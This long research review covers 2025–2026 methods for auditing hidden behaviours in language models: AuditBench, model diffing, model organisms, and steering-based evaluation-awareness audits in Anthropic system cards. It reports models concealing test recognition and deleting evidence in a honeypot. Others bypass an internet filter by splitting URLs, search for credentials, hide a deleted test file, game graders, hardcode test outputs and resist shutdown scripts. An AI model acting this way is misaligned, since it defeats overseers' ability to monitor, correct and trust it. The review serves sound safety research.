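Human auditors are scarce, and nobody can audit the same model blind twice, so AuditBench replaces them with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the benchmark's 14 behaviours with both recipes and trained against confession in both ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent can chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 attempts at each model.

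Some of the tools need only the model's text. Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue a passage. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, an auxiliary language model writes varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results at once. The agent can also read conversations between the model and Petri, a separate auditing program.

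| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on the transcript-trained equivalents, and they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models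 trained with KTO.

A company relying on these results would choose the scaffolded black-box tools, but the ranking of tools depends partly on how the test models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on document-trained models, which were fine-tuned to produce the kind of document that text completion invites. Sheshadri and colleagues link its success to that training. The results give little basis for ranking tools on the models that conceal best, which were trained on transcripts with KTO. On these, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

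AuditBench also leaves out most of the methods at issue in this dispute. Among its white-box tools, only steering changes the model's activations rather than just reading them, and none traces a circuit. The low scores are a reason to doubt SAEs and oracles as auditing aids, but the benchmark does not test attribution graphs or activation patching.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

An agent can fail to recognise the answer even when a tool's output reveals it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They found it by having a judge who knew the answer assess how informative the tool's output was, then comparing those assessments with how often the agent succeeded.

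In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps largely because it takes these choices away from the agent.

Other tools gave the agent leads that distracted it from better ones. With Petri's transcripts, the agent had 41 successes in 64 runs at recognising a model that defers to mistaken users, compared with 17 without them. But its successes on a model with strong views about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Agents that had read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

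Finally, the agent sometimes saw a relevant clue but did not know what to ask next. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. SAE features were more useful in another case, where the agent had to detect a hidden bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight when it also saw SAE features about governance and regulation. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

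The gap complicates the case for using interpretability to generate hypotheses, where low reliability is supposed to be tolerable, because false leads measurably hindered an agent with a limited budget. They might hinder a stronger agent or an experienced person less, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

An auditor who has both a model organism and its base model can compare them to infer what changed during fine-tuning, a method called model diffing (*Diff Mining*, 2026). The method worked so well on model organisms that it raised doubts about the organisms.

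Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both models the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated, at a middle layer,

δ(j) = average over passages of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)

This average, δ, contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning, even though the passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. It should have contained little if fine-tuning had affected only that behaviour. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ translated into words about cooking and science. The team also added a multiple of δ to a model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained to like cats wrote about a cat café, and a model trained on reckless financial advice wrote about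 tripling one's risk.

The study covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every example in an organism's fine-tuning data concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its error by always favouring that subject. Removing δ made the organisms worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. A commercial model learns from far more varied material and may contain no such signal.

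Later diffing results on AuditBench are consistent with this worry. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a white-box method that subtracts the base model's weights from the organism's, breaks the difference into components ordered by size, and keeps only the largest. This method improved substantially on earlier ones for document-trained models, but was close to the baseline for transcript-trained models. A black-box method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' word preferences matched its performance. The black-box method can also work without the base model, by comparing the organism with a reference model instructed to be safe.

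*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters towards it. A model that already has the behaviour adopts it more strongly than one that does not. This distinguished seven AuditBench models with planted behaviours from the unmodified Qwen model. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch. The paper also applies the method to behaviours that arose naturally in open models, which most work on planted behaviours does not do.

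### The Model Organism Lottery

By 2026 there was good reason to think that an auditing tool's score depends on how the test model was built. Earlier studies had not isolated this effect, because their test models also differed in how strongly they showed the planted behaviour, and more obvious behaviour is easier to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed that difference as far as they could.

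The researchers planted three harmless quirks in two small open models: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training until the versions showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all were within six percentage points of the reference version. The researchers also checked that the quirk rarely appeared elsewhere and that a language model could not guess it from ordinary samples, and they set aside a group that failed the second check. Including variants, the suite had 61 model organisms.

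One of the seven methods is meant to be more realistic than the rest. Because the training data of OLMo, one of the two models, is public, the team could repeat a stage of its original training with the quirk built into part of the data. The model then learns the quirk alongside everything else at that stage, rather than in separate training afterwards.

They also made 96 "students" by distillation, training a clean model of the other type to imitate the answers of either an organism or a model that had only been instructed to show the quirk. A student acquires the quirk without seeing the documents or demonstrations that created it.

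Models that displayed the quirk equally often still varied widely in how easily tools could find it. An investigator that used activation oracles and did not know the quirk identified it in 41.1% of cases on the trained organisms and 16.3% on their students. Among students, the rate also varied with the teacher's training and was 5.6% when the teacher was trained with DPO and 28.9% when it was trained on transcripts. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the quirk is easier to find in ordinary organisms partly because their stylistically odd training data leaves traces, which a student trained only on the teacher's normal answers does not inherit.

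The ranking of the seven training methods by how easy their quirks were to detect mostly changed from quirk to quirk and from tool to tool, and sometimes between the two base models. This makes it hard for a benchmark to correct for the training method, as it could if, say, document training always produced the easiest organisms. The main consistent result was that the realistic version ranked last or second to last with oracles and steering. Changing only the source of the training data, with the quirk and method fixed, also shifted the results. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, so the variation is not just noise, although the team could repeat the training for only one quirk, which was hard to detect throughout.

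The tools did not perform well either. They worked best when researchers could use them to compare an organism with its base model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to compare against. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

These findings come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. Models this small probably can't deceive deliberately, and deliberate deception may look quite different inside a model. The team ran only the oracles on every student. But the general point does not depend on small models. In AuditBench, whose models have 70 billion parameters, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of organism to 22.2% on the hardest, and the traces that Minder and colleagues found appeared in models of up to 32 billion parameters.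 It is still unknown whether recipes matter as much, or in the same ways, at the size of a frontier model.

### Organisms that are damaged as well as altered

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two versions of the cake-baking organism that both display the quirk in 71% of cases. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other repeats itself. An auditor's result on the second version may reflect the damage more than the tool being tested.

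The researchers measured how far the model organisms had moved from their base models in general knowledge, conversation quality and reasoning style. Among 19 organisms from the Lottery suite, the logit lens tended to reveal quirks better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Some of the unexplained variation in the Lottery may therefore reflect damage to the models.

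Minder and colleagues had found that careless training makes organisms too easy to interpret, but here it apparently makes them harder. A method's failure on an organism had seemed to be fairly strong evidence against the method. Researchers now need to check the organism as well, because it may be a broken model in which little can be interpreted.

The pattern is not uniform, though. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained 163 organisms with biases in medical reasoning. A relative of the logit lens detected more of a racial bias in organisms with better medical accuracy, but less of a gender bias in organisms that were better at conversation. The paper presents both results as evidence that such measures predict what a tool will find. But if the direction of the correlation changes with the behaviour, these measures are of limited use for a behaviour nobody has identified yet. All of these results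 are correlations, as the paper acknowledges.

Its practical advice is to prefer DPO to imitation, and then to move the organism part of the way back towards its base model:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

Setting q to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the planted behaviour. In one test model with a planted age bias, general abilities recovered as q fell to 0.8, and the bias did not weaken. Below 0.8, the bias soon became too weak to count.

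Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, raise a more basic doubt, about whether some well-known organisms have a stable character to discover. They asked each model 175 clear questions 20 times and had a language model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p(k) is the share of answers in position k, then

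H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

and e^H is the effective number of positions. A model that always agrees with itself scores 1, and one that splits evenly between two incompatible answers scores 2. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. The organisms scored higher, some of them far higher. One, which had learned to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, which researchers had described as adopting the persona of Hitler, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself.

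Such a model has no definite "goal" for an explanation to describe faithfully. These model organisms come from research on how narrow training produces general misbehaviour, not from auditing benchmarks, so the finding may not apply to AuditBench. The two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, which suggests general damage.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. The obvious one is to mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found that this removed most of the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues held behaviour strength constant and made eight comparisons with oracles. Mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data because it gave their organisms' reasoning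 a recognisable style. Graham and colleagues found, in a small number of trials, that mixing was the only measure they tested that restored consistency. These results do not strictly contradict one another, since each group measured something different, but they mean that no set procedure can yet be relied on to make an organism realistic.

### Poor stand-ins, or a test that found its own faults

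A sceptic can conclude from these results that model organisms are poor stand-ins for the models that matter. A benchmark score reflects both the quality of the tool and the way the organism was trained, and the field has spent much effort measuring the latter. Szablewski and colleagues write of "substantial doubt" about current organisms as proxies, and Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from a few weeks of exploratory work, calls for much more natural ones. Someone who wants to scale now would conclude that researchers should work on behaviours that arise by themselves in deployed models.

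The same history also supports the other side, because the work on test models is among the field's best examples of researchers finding and correcting errors in their own methods. Minder and colleagues reported the traces in October 2025, and AuditBench varied its training methods partly in response. The Lottery study then controlled for behaviour strength, which AuditBench had not done. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-ran part of the Lottery suite and found a factor that the study had missed. Each correction came from people who could download the models and repeat the tests, and the sequence took about a year. Nothing comparable has happened to the circuits that Anthropic traced in Haiku.

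The second reading describes the process better, since finding that a measure is flawed is progress, but the earlier scores are still wrong. Harder model organisms are also not necessarily more realistic. Distillation makes quirks difficult to find, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend it as an easy way to make hard tests. Only studies of tendencies that emerge in frontier models can settle whether those tendencies resemble distilled quirks, quirks trained in through documents, or neither.

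*I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a forum post, argues that artificial problems, such as planted behaviours, will usually be better stand-ins for future dangers than current problems are, because future systems may know they are being tested and scheme against their testers. Prefilling, for instance, might work today only because models don't check for it. AuditBench partly attempts to build in such resistance, and nearly every tool failed on its hardest models. But training a model not to mention a flaw still falls short of creating one that understands an audit and plans around it.

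A known answer can therefore show whether an auditor was right about this organism, but extending the result to other models requires further argument. *on model organisms 1*, another forum post, asks researchers to state what they are studying: language models in general, the effects of a particular intervention, or a model with a particular property. An organism trained on insecure code can be good evidence of what insecure code does to a model but poor evidence of what deception looks like inside one. For auditing tools, the further argument consists of ordinary experimental care. Szablewski and colleagues ask benchmark developers to use several training methods and base models and to report how strongly each organism shows its behaviour. Developers can also include the simple comparison that exposed the SAE's weakness in the auditing game, and a null test on an unmodified model.

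## 2025–2026: causal tools in pre-release audits of frontier models

Unlike researchers with a model organism, a company that audits a model before release is studying the model that matters but doesn't know what there is to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals.

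### Signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

As training progressed, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more and more often that its situation looked like a test. Claude models rarely do anything harmful after writing this, so good results in such tests may not carry over to real use. Testers could discard the responses that mention a test and judge the rest, but this fails if a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic calls this unverbalised evaluation awareness, and calls it verbalised when the model does mention the test.

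To look for the second kind, Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer of the model and compared the model early in post-training, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with the finished version. The team ranked features by how much their activation had grown on various sets of prompts. On the safety tests, several of the ten largest increases were in features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content, while features barely changed on ordinary documents. One set of these tests consisted of "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Here the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not reflect anything the model had written about being tested.

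A second method exaggerates the difference between two models. For every possible next token, it calculates

amplified logit = new logit + α (new logit − old logit)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. If a token's logit rose from 2 to 3, α = 1 makes it 4. When the team amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its responses. In one scenario, the amplified version mentioned a test but Sonnet 4.5 did not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had the tendency, but too weakly for it to appear in the text.

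Neither method shows that these representations affect what the model does, but the results suggest what had changed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model independently, found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic therefore thinks that the model may have been able to recognise tests since early in post-training, and that later training made this recognition more prominent.

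### Suppressing the recognition

The causal experiment used 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features: the four that had first drawn attention (for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety) and six that researchers found by less systematic means, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as one describing an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and one describing an AI in a conversation with a user. To suppress a vector v, the team changed the activation h at every token to

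h − s v

where s sets the strength. If s is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled responses from the analysis.

| Safety test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
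| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but only some led to misaligned actions. The older Sonnet 4, without any steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than that under every vector. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression, which sometimes pushed its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. This suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

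In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played a company's assistant that had been leaking proprietary techniques to students. It learned from emails that a compliance scan was coming and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without being recorded. The model normally refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed the testing-versus-conversation vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This is some evidence that awareness of being tested, which the model had not verbalised, contributed to the refusal.

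The team also steered the model during 50 longer audits, in which another AI model plays the user and invents situations. Suppressing the fake-content feature or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of bad behaviour clearly more than steering random features at the same strength did. The bad behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, not the model pursuing aims of its own.

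### Three doubts about the experiment

Steering strongly enough in any direction might disrupt a model's behavior, so as a control Anthropic also steered with ten random SAE features scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. On the honeypots, these reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions. This control is useful but small. If each vector counts as one observation, the formula for null tests described earlier gives a p of at least 1/11, or about 0.09, however extreme the best vector's result. The 8–9% figure was also the highest among 14 candidates. Several of the 14 caused misaligned actions and none of the ten random features did, which is more convincing. However, the random features matched only the SAE vectors in size. The team did not adjust the four prompt-based vectors to a standard size, and one of these produced the deleted files.

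The steering might also have impaired the model generally. Removing garbled responses is only a partial safeguard, because a model can reason badly in fluent sentences. In the deleted-files case, the steered model did not discuss the deletion at all, although unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that the steering either made the model take every available action without weighing the ethics or made it reason somewhat worse. Steering with random features does not rule out general damage, because many of those features are probably inactive on these prompts and may disturb the model less. A better control would suppress unrelated features that are just as active on the same text.

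Finally, a vector may contain more than its label suggests. If it mixed recognition of tests with ethical caution, suppressing it would cause misbehaviour simply by weakening that caution. Anthropic cannot rule this out but considers it less likely, because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad conduct and the features' strongest examples do not seem to concern ethics. However, labels based on examples can be unreliable, as the addition features in Haiku showed.

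The company also checked whether the features mattered without steering. It took ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version of the model, because the final version produced too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the responses that didn't mention one, the four main features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on one occasion and badly on another. The same difference between what a strong intervention can do and what a pathway normally contributes had also limited the conclusions from the Dallas experiment.

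Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 did well on some tests partly because it recognised them as tests, but the company does not understand the mechanism. It found no sign of strategic deception, and suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles. It recommends making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release. The immediate practical lesson was that tests needed to be more realistic. Anthropic released the model under a safety level chosen on the basis of the model's capabilities.

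### Better controls for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) repeats the experiment with several improvements. The team scaled its vectors by a common rule, applied them at every layer, and set the strength at about the highest level that rarely produced strange output. It also built its random controls the same way as the test vectors, from pairs of similar sentences, such as one in which a train arrives at a station and one in which it leaves. These controls resemble the test vectors more closely than the earlier random SAE features did.

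Of four vectors for recognising tests, only the testing-versus-conversation vector clearly increased misaligned behaviour when suppressed in the automated audits. Opus 4.6 with this vector suppressed did worse than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. The increase came mainly from the model cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail or sabotage.

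Only one of the four vectors worked, and it is also unclear what that vector represents. Its two prompts differ in whether the AI is being tested, but the second also presents an ordinary conversation with a user. Steering away from the first and towards the second might make the model more accommodating to users, which would also increase cooperation with misuse. A vector contrasting ordinary conversation with another situation that is not a test would help to distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same in real use, and suppressing this would make it look more dangerous than it is.

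The card also reports a test of whether Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. The team used steering to suppress either the model's recognition of tests or its tendency to refuse, and neither changed the scores significantly. This is evidence against hidden underperformance on those questions. It also shows that the steering did not damage the model's ability to answer them, though a loss of judgement over a long task would be harder to detect with a multiple-choice test.

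The suppression was also incomplete. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response in its blackmail scenario and used an activation oracle to describe the activations in words. Steering almost eliminated written mentions of a test, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of awareness in a fairly high share of responses. This measure could overstate awareness, since one suggestive description out of 50 was enough for a response to count. But if it is even roughly right, the low rate of blackmail under steering does not show how Opus 4.6 would act if it believed the situation was real.

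In a smaller case, Opus 4.6 worked out during training that a triangle's area was 24 but kept writing 48, even as it wrote that this was a mistake. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic could check this against the training data, where an incorrect label had rewarded the answer 48. The error allowed the kind of check that model organisms provide, though nobody had planted it. If companies collected such training accidents, they could be a source of realistic test cases.

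### Mythos Preview and the direction of a cause

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model's *System Card* (2026) attributes this largely to its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the decision was not based on interpretability. White-box methods did play a part earlier. Before giving its staff wide access to the model, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of part of the card, the review team included interpretability staff and alignment researchers.

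Interpretability tools also influenced training. Anthropic regularly sampled the model's training sessions and measured SAE features associated with deception, cheating and similar concerns. A Claude model sorted the sessions with unusually high activations, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Rewarding such workarounds might teach a model to ignore implied restrictions. The company sometimes fixed problems found this way but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. This follows Amodei's advice, though repeatedly fixing problems found by a monitor raises a weaker form of his worry.

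The most informative causal experiment tested destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The team cut off real coding sessions just before the damage and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue each one many times with different vectors added. Vectors for peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive-emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar sessions. Agreement between steered and unsteered results is stronger evidence than either alone, and the original Sonnet 4.5 audit had found only weak agreement. But the researchers chose the vectors they report from a large panel, and repeating the experiment on new sessions would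 show how much that selection contributed to the results.

Another experiment makes steering results in general harder to interpret. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also stopped the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In other sessions, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, and only stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden idea and its wrongness.

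A researcher who tested only one direction or strength could therefore conclude that the feature promotes the behaviour, prevents it or has no effect, depending on which one they chose. The evaluation-awareness experiments in the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview audits used a single strength. Testing several strengths in both directions would take little extra work and would show whether those results also depend on these choices.

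When the team suppressed three vectors linked to tests and monitoring, an early version of Mythos Preview again cooperated more with misuse, though it still misbehaved less overall than the unsteered Opus 4.6. The average deception score rose slightly, but no steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Cooperation with misuse rose similarly in three generations of models, so the first result is less likely to have been a fluke. The objections to the method still apply, because the three experiments share most of its assumptions.

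Anthropic also measured how often the model's activations suggested that it recognised a test. It used an activation verbaliser, its new name for its version of the activation oracle, and excluded scenarios that openly mention evaluation. In the automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of awareness, mostly unverbalised, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, the team applied the same method to 465 coding sessions from real use inside the company, where only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed such signs. But these sessions were mostly routine, and the company notes that false alarms may be more common when the stakes are high, as in the dramatic dilemmas that fill the audits. A separate probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

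The tools also disagreed about a case where the model deleted a test file without reporting it. The verbaliser described concern about grading on roughly a tenth of the tokens, but no SAE feature for grading appeared. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suspects that its SAE was too small to contain the feature. That may be correct, but a rule for which tool to trust would be more useful if Anthropic had set it before seeing the disagreement. The team did not test whether this apparent awareness of a grader changed the model's actions.

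The team had less success explaining how training had produced the overeager behaviour. The effects of individual features changed during training, and the team struggled to link changes in behaviour to changes in activations. As in the auditing game, a simple search of the training data sometimes worked, here for commands or phrases typical of the behaviour.

### From occasional experiments to constant monitoring

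By June 2026 this kind of reading had become routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes probes that ran on every training session for most of post-training. An AI investigator then examined suspicious sessions with a tool that turns activations into short descriptions. The company again fixed some of the problems it found, without training on the probe scores.

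Such readings add more in some cases than in others. In one audit, Mythos 5 was told not to access the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It then split the web address into fragments so that the filter would not recognise it. The tool described this as a trick to bypass the filter, which was already clear from the command. In another case, the model described in detail an image that was missing from the prompt. From the text alone, this could have been an honest mistake, but the descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. This suggests, though it does not prove, that the model represented its answer as false.

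In a third case, Mythos 5 was asked to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one search. Its activations seemed to indicate that it was about to run out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. If that representation caused the early stop, suppressing it should make the model search for longer, and suppressing unrelated representations of the same size should not. Until someone runs this test, the explanation is a hypothesis. Anthropic also warns that its tool can produce false details and does not reliably report the model's thoughts.

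The company did run causal tests on a related question, whether the model takes account of how a grader will score its work. Signs of this increased during training and were less common in real use. Steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. This risk differs from concealed malice. A model can learn to write reports that please a grader, and users may then receive reports written for a grader instead of for them.

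All of these readings assume that a representation the model can put into words also affects what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), which introduced the term "J-space", addressed this general question. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a shared channel that makes information available to many separate processes. Saying that a language model has one is a causal claim. It predicts that changing one representation in the workspace should consistently alter the model's reports, reasoning and choices, while equally large changes elsewhere should not. The paper's "Jacobian lens" shares its name with the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output of a function responds to a small change in each input. Because the Jacobian describes only small changes, evidence for a workspace must also come from interventions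 large enough to change behaviour, with controls of the same size.

### Who can repeat an audit

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments, because the models' weights are private, like Haiku's. Publishing the vectors would not help, because a vector from one model means nothing in another. Releasing the final weights would not be enough either, because the follow-up on natural behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 used an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic did its white-box work on Mythos Preview with various early versions, some of which misbehaved more than the finished model. An outside team would need those versions, the prompts and the software that ran the audits.

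Outsiders test the models' behaviour before release, and their results can limit how a model's internals are interpreted, as the UK institute's finding about Sonnet 4.5 shows. They can also apply the same method to large open models, as Goodfire's steering of Kimi K2 suggests. That would show how often suppressing a model's supposed awareness of being tested has side effects, or how often a randomly chosen vector has the same effect, but not whether the claim about Sonnet 4.5 is true.

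A company could allow more outside testing without giving away its weights. An outside team could send vectors and prompts to a company-run system, receive the model's responses, and choose its own controls. The team would still have to trust the company to run the right version of the model, but it could test the vectors that a sceptic would choose. This matters because the choice of control has been the weakest part of several of these experiments. The company has good reason to publish such results fairly, and has published many unflattering ones. Still, it both builds the models and selects which internal representations to investigate, and readers cannot see the analyses it left out.

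### What small test models could not have shown

Some of these discoveries did not need a frontier model. Researchers could probably have used an openly downloadable model to find a feature whose effect reverses with strength, and a small model can also memorise a wrong label. Auditors found them first in large models because those were the models people were studying.

The change in Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, is a fact about the training of a particular commercial model. Researchers can train a small model to behave well only when it recognises a test, and use it to check whether steering removes that behaviour. But they couldn't have learned from it that Anthropic's ordinary training had unintentionally strengthened such recognition in Sonnet 4.5, that suppressing it would raise honeypot misbehaviour from zero to at most 8–9%, or that the same comparison would reveal no similarly worrying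 pattern in Opus 4.6. How much of a model's apparent good behaviour depended on the test varied between models, and even between stages of training.

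## 2025–2026: judging methods by usefulness, and the dispute over readable neurons

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a new strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up its earlier aim of complete reverse-engineering, meaning a full account of how a network computes its output. It now chooses problems that bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, turns out well. It tries simple methods before complicated ones and judges results by whether they help with a concrete task. The announcement's opening example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

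Part of the reason was that models had begun to show behaviours worth studying that earlier ones did not, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team was also disappointed with ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. Most existing methods struggle with large models that write long chains of reasoning and operate other software. Components can also compensate for one another, as researchers had already found in GPT-2 small, and this still makes the results of causal interventions harder to interpret.

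### What a proxy task is

A project of this kind begins with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well if achieved. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can rarely work on it directly. Instead they choose a proxy task, which is an objective task on a present-day model that gives evidence of progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would persuade the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

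One example is a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. Training data can contain a misleading cue that developers cannot realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training, and the model may learn to rely on it. The North Star was to control what a model learns in such cases. For the proxy task, the researchers used data in which every example contained a cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. This was hard because no example could teach the model that the cue was irrelevant. Several ideas failed, including removing the unwanted concept from the training updates. The researchers succeeded by finding the part of the activations that represented the concept and ablating it during fine-tuning.

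A proxy task can also test an explanation. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as when the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could also backtrack fairly well. They inferred that the training had largely taught the model when to use skills it already had. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered much of the reasoning model's performance, which would be surprising if the training had mostly taught new skills.

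The team recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning before trying anything more elaborate. It followed this advice when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation did not hold for every model.

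### The results that changed the team's mind about SAEs

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features. SAEs improved on this measure, but the researchers did not know how much this improvement mattered. The error never reached zero, and nobody knew how low it had to be.

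Practical tasks were more informative. Probes built from a few SAE features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, though the team had predicted they would because the features were interpretable. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In one study by other researchers, they seemed better at detecting personal information, but they did worse on English-only data. The team considers the best steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit to be one that came from a single pair of prompts, although it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against something as abstract as a model's recognition that it is being tested.

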